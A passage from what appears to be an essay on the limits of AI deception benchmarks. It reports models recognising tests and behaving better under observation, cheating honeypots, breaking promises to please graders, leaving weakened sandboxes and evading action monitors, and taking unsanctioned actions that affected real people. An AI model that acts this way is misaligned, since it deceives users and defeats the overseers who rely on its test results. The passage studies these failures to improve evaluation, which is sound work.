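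Box-ticking is a more serious worry, because it can make a bad dataset look good. The EU's auditors found it even among professionals. The law requires countries to use standard errors when they analyse how representative their labour surveys are, and some countries sent them to Eurostat, which did not use them in its own analysis. Accurate data can also score badly on a metric. In ETSI's trial on the census records, 31% of men and 11% of women were high earners, a gap that counted as a warning sign of bias under the metric. The gap may bias a hiring program trained on the data, but it may also be a true record of unequal pay, in which case changing the data to pass the check would make them less accurate.

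Rules that require evidence are harder to satisfy with empty paperwork than rules that require a procedure. An author can carelessly tick a box that says "The author has validated the judge", but an auditor can check a claim like "The judge caught 45 of 50 deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 honest ones" by regrading some of the answers. An author could still invent the numbers, but most people who tick boxes carelessly would not commit fraud.

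Requiring approval could also delay tests. If approval took six months and companies replaced their models twice a year, each test would be approved only after the model it was meant for had been replaced. A dataset written in a week in response to a newly discovered kind of deception may be more useful than a certified one about used cars. The UK system suggests a way to avoid the delay. When ONS's employment estimates lost accreditation, it kept publishing them as "official statistics in development", with advice on what they could and couldn't support, so users still got timely figures. New datasets could likewise be published first and checked later, as long as they are labelled accurately.

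### Stricter rules where more depends on the score

The objections are strongest against a single standard for all datasets. A lighter set of rules could apply to exploratory work, where researchers want to find out whether a behaviour exists. The author would state the dataset's purpose, describe how the items were made, list known faults and avoid presenting the score as a measure of how often the behaviour occurs with real users. Stricter rules would apply when someone uses the score to decide whether to release a model. Those might include an outside check of the items, a measurement of the judge's error rates on the new model's answers, and sign-off by a person who doesn't answer to the product team.

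Whether the stricter rules apply should depend on how a dataset is used, because its authors can't predict how others will use it. Suppose a student publishes the 500 prompts as an experiment, and two years later a company cites them as evidence that its new model is safe. The student shouldn't have to pay for an audit when publishing the prompts. The company chose to rely on the score and can afford to have the prompts checked. This also answers much of the objection that standards favour large laboratories, since those laboratories would bear the heaviest costs.

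The checks also need to be stricter when the score is close to the limit. If a company has decided not to release a model that deceives users in more than 30% of the test conversations, a score of 12% with a margin of error of 5.5 points is good enough, and a few faulty prompts won't change the decision. If the limit is 15%, the margin alone means the true rate could be above it, and more templates and a second judge become worth paying for. The company would have to set the limit before seeing the score. Otherwise it could choose one that the model passes comfortably and skip the checks.

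Companies could avoid all of this by relying on internal tests, as the developers in the interviews say they already do. Some secrecy is reasonable, because internal tests may contain customers' conversations or working attacks. But a company can report how many items a test had, how often the judge was wrong and who could have stopped the release without revealing any prompts. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask developers of the most powerful models for information about their evaluations, and the Commission could ask for these details too.

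## Which failures would a dataset that met every standard still miss?

Suppose the 500 prompts have passed every check. The labels are correct, the margins of error are accurate, the documentation is complete, and a maintainer promptly corrects mistakes. A new model then takes the test and never deceives the user. The model may be honest. It may also have recognised the test, its developer may have tuned it to do well on similar prompts, or it may deceive people too rarely for 500 prompts to reveal it. A quality report on the dataset can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on the model.

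### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model that deceives customers only when it believes they are real could get a perfect score on a dataset that met every standard.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in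 its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out an answer, that the evaluator was reading that text.

The model suspected it was being tested in 96% of runs, but that figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what it did. It would also help to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If it does in 90% of real conversations, a model that behaves well whenever it is suspicious will mostly behave well with customers too. But if the rate is only 1%, the model can tell tests from real use, and a good test score is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

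Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recognising a used-car test probably takes much less reasoning. A forum overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that researchers who examined the internal states of an earlier Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

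In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But its outputs more often expressed suspicion of being tested than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

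Better training would lower the 39%, but so would a better ability to spot tests. Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about which of the two made newer models behave better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test of hacking skill with internet access.

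In Anthropic's more detailed measure of awareness, researchers use tools that read the model's internal states during an audit, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Such an estimate matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better to impress the evaluator, or more recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

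The effect may also be small. Anthropic said of Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier 2026 model, that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. AISI is more cautious about its own results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In later tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

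### One prompt, two models

A small experiment shows how the same item can work on one model and fail on the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task that deliberately leaves the model an easy way to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

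| Model | Cheating without the extra line | Cheating with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by 27 percentage points. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. The line might also have made the newer model more careful without convincing it of anything.

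peralice's other results point the same way, though. On a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flaws that it could exploit, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the threefold difference between the models on the honeypots comes mostly from Fable 5.2's ability to recognise a honeypot.

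Whether a prompt is realistic therefore depends partly on the model reading it. An auditor can check once that an inspection report mentions a fault, and the result holds for every model. But a used-car prompt that looks real to the auditor may not look real to a newer model, which may have learned that an instruction to close the sale rarely appears right next to a damaging report except in a test. Writing subtler prompts helps for a while, but nobody can certify a dataset as realistic for models that don't exist yet.

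The evaluator can instead measure recognition for each model and publish it with the score. One way is to repeat peralice's comparison on the 500 prompts. If deception dropped sharply when the extra line was present, that would suggest the model behaves better under observation. But a small drop would not be reassuring if the model already suspected a test without the line, because the line would then add no information. An evaluator could instead state that the conversation is real, but a suspicious model has no reason to believe it.

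### When the score becomes the target

A model can get a misleading score without recognising that it is being tested. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. He was writing about relationships between money and interest rates that broke down after the authorities began to rely on them. In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the related argument that using an indicator for decisions creates pressure to corrupt it, and that the indicator then distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors teaching disadvantaged children in Texarkana were paid according to the children's test scores, and they taught the answers to questions on the test.

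Official statistics have the same weakness when a lot depends on them. EU rules limit government deficits to 3% of national output. In October 2009, when the European Statistics Code of Practice had existed for four years, Greece raised its figure for its 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%.

Goodhart's law can work without any dishonesty, whereas Campbell's usually involves people who bend the rules. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on the 500 prompts. On average the versions deceive real users 12% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each version's score also differs from its real rate because of the particular prompts in the test, again with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 4%, but its real rate will be about 8%. Half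 the apparent improvement is real. The rest comes from choosing a version that happens to suit these prompts, so running the same test again won't remove it. A search for contamination would find nothing, because the developer did not train on any test items.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure much more strongly. A grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developer wants, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards honesty, either kind of model would behave honestly and get a perfect score on the 500 prompts.

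Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model, and train each on invented documents about its grader. One set of documents says that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set says the reverse.
2. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
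3. Compare how often they break it. A model that cares only about what its developer wants should follow the leadership's preference in both cases. A model that wants to please its grader should do the opposite.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

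These were research versions of o3, not the one people used, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point. But the difference between 87% and 9% is very large for about 300 runs per condition. Højmark and colleagues also found that training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

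In practice, a good score on an alignment test can't distinguish a model with good intentions from one that is good at guessing what graders like. The comparison with documents requires retraining the model, so outsiders can run it on open models but not on most commercial ones. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized the setup. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

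A model can also interfere with the test itself, and AISI has detected attempts to cheat in its own evaluations.

### No failures in 500 trials

A test can miss rare failures even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For 500 trials the bound is 0.6%, and for larger n it is very close to 3/n, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier.

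| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

The 500 prompts give a weaker bound than the one in the first row because they come from only 50 templates. With the earlier design effect of 3.7, they count as 135 independent trials, and the bound rises to 2.2%. If a template's ten variants always give the same result, the bound is 5.8%. It is impossible to tell from a perfect score which bound is right, because estimating the correlation between variants requires results that differ.

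Grading three million trials would be a serious problem. A judge that correctly passes 97% of honest answers would raise 90,000 false alarms, which would take people 4,500 hours to check at three minutes each. If the judge catches only 90% of lies, the test needs 3.3 million clean trials to give the same bound, and if it catches 60%, it needs five million.

Testing where failures are most likely takes far fewer trials. Suppose a researcher thinks that the model will deceive people only in negotiations over large sums, which make up one conversation in a thousand. Running 3,000 trials on such negotiations with no deception would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate there, which adds at most one failure per million conversations overall. But this bounds the overall failure rate only if the researcher is right that the model never deceives anyone in the other 999 of every thousand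 conversations.

Another approach is to extrapolate, as engineers do when they estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from 50 years of records. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt, they estimated the probability of a bad answer, even when it was tiny, and studied how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts. This let them forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method works if the rare failures are extreme versions of what the test already shows, but it can't predict a failure with a separate cause, such as a hidden instruction that makes the model lie on a certain date.

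None of these calculations helps if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model never deceives users when it recognises a test, but does so in 2% of conversations it believes are real. If it recognises 96% of the dataset's prompts as tests, it has a 67% chance of a perfect score on 500 independent prompts. With three million prompts, the researcher would see about 2,400 deceptions, a rate of 0.08% with a tiny margin of error. The rate for real users could be 2%, which is 25 times as high.

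### Survey respondents who change their answers

Statisticians have long worked with subjects who react to measurement. The US survey behind the official unemployment rate interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Each month's sample includes households at all eight stages, and chance decides which household is at which stage, so the eight groups should have about the same unemployment rate. But in the first half of 2014, the rate was about 7.5% among households in their first month and 6.1% among those in their last. Krueger, Mas and Niu found that this pattern had grown considerably over time, mainly because people were less likely to report looking for work in later interviews.

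Surveys can change what people do as well as what they say. In *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, Zwane and colleagues (2011) randomly chose whom to survey in several field experiments. Being surveyed about health made people more likely to treat their drinking water and to buy medical insurance. In two studies of small loans, being surveyed had no effect on borrowing.

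This design transfers fairly well to AI. A model normally remembers nothing between test runs, but its developer may adjust later versions after seeing the results. Evaluators can introduce random groups of templates at different times, as the unemployment survey does with households, and compare the results as with the public and private templates discussed earlier. This comparison won't detect a model that recognises every test, old or new, because the model will do equally well on all the groups.

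Survey respondents also tend to give the approved answer. For example, researchers who check public voting records find that some non-voters say they voted. One remedy is randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a common version, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers the sensitive question truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell why a particular person said "yes", but the researcher can still estimate the true share. If 55% say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 5 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 10%.

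Randomised response, in which a private coin flip decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a preset answer, probably wouldn't help with a model trained to please graders. It works on people because they fear the consequences of their own answer and don't much mind what the survey as a whole shows. A model's developer cares about the overall result rather than any single answer. The coin flips don't hide that result, so the model still has an incentive to give the answers graders want.

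### Random tax audits

Tax evasion is probably the closest match to the problem of hidden misbehaviour. Ordinary audits can't show how common evasion is, because tax authorities choose suspicious returns to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns for research. It samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others, then weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check these returns more thoroughly than usual and compare them with information from employers, banks and others.

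Even a thorough examiner misses things. Jonathan Feinstein's *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991) corrects for this by using differences in how much examiners find. Suppose two examiners handle similar returns, and one finds an average of $1,000 in concealed income while the other finds $600. If the first finds everything, the second misses 40%, and the tax authority can adjust the second examiner's results upwards. But if the first finds only 80%, the true average is $1,250. Comparing the two examiners doesn't show which is the case, so the correction needs an assumption about how much the best examiners miss.

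That assumption can fail badly for the most skilled evaders. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton et al., 2021) found that random audits rarely detect income hidden in foreign accounts or complicated business structures. It estimates that the richest 1% fail to report more than 20% of their true income, including about six percentage points of sophisticated evasion that the audits miss.

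The design is useful for AI because the selection happens after the behaviour. Taxpayers file their returns before anyone selects them for an audit, so by the time they learn of the audit, they can no longer change the return. A company could likewise draw conversations at random from last month's logs and have people examine them closely. Nobody had chosen those conversations when the model replied, so it couldn't have detected which ones were tests. This is the main advantage over the 500 prompts, all of which the model can detect as tests before it answers.

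The correction for missed cases should transfer too, and in one way it is easier for AI, because two teams can read the same conversation, while sending two examiners to the same taxpayer would be intrusive. Suppose two teams separately read the same 10,000 conversations. One finds 40 deceptions, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both sets. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%, so its 40 cases are probably about 80% of the total. That gives an estimate of 50 deceptions, or 0.5%. But if another 20 deceptions were too subtle for either team to find, the teams' results would be the same and the true rate would be 0.7%.

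More capable models may produce more of these invisible cases. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, according to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Auditors could measure their detection rate by planting known lies among the conversations, but a lie invented by a researcher may be easier to spot than one from a more capable model.

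Auditors also need independent evidence of the truth. The IRS estimated that in 2014–2016 people failed to report about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but 55% of income that few or no third parties report. An auditor with a car's inspection report can easily see that an AI model hid a fault. But if the model gave a false reason for recommending one supplier over another, the auditor may have no document to check it against. Records that an agent could have altered are weaker evidence than records kept out of its reach.

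*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, some of whom received letters before they filed, warning of a likely or certain audit. The letters made people report more of the income that nobody else reported to the authorities. Adding a line about a benchmark, as peralice did, is much the same experiment on a model. But the Danish researchers could assume that people without a letter thought an audit unlikely, and evaluators can't assume this about a model that suspects a test in most runs.

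A model may also behave better because it expects someone to review its real conversations. The audits then deter bad behaviour, as they do with taxpayers, and the estimate is still right for the service they cover, but not for copies of the model that run without logs. Taxpayers, however, mostly make separate decisions, so evasion rates change slowly. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a single new situation could change the behaviour of all of them at once, and last month's audit may then be a poor guide to next month.

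Random audits can't replace testing before release, because a new model has no real conversations to audit. A company could first release the model to a small group of customers, limit what it can do, and audit a random sample of their conversations before a wider release. Strangers would be reading customers' conversations, so the company would need the customers' permission. If auditors examined 10,000 conversations and found no deception, the 95% upper bound on the share of deceptive conversations would be 0.03%. If they could detect only 60% of deceptive conversations, the bound would be 0.05%.
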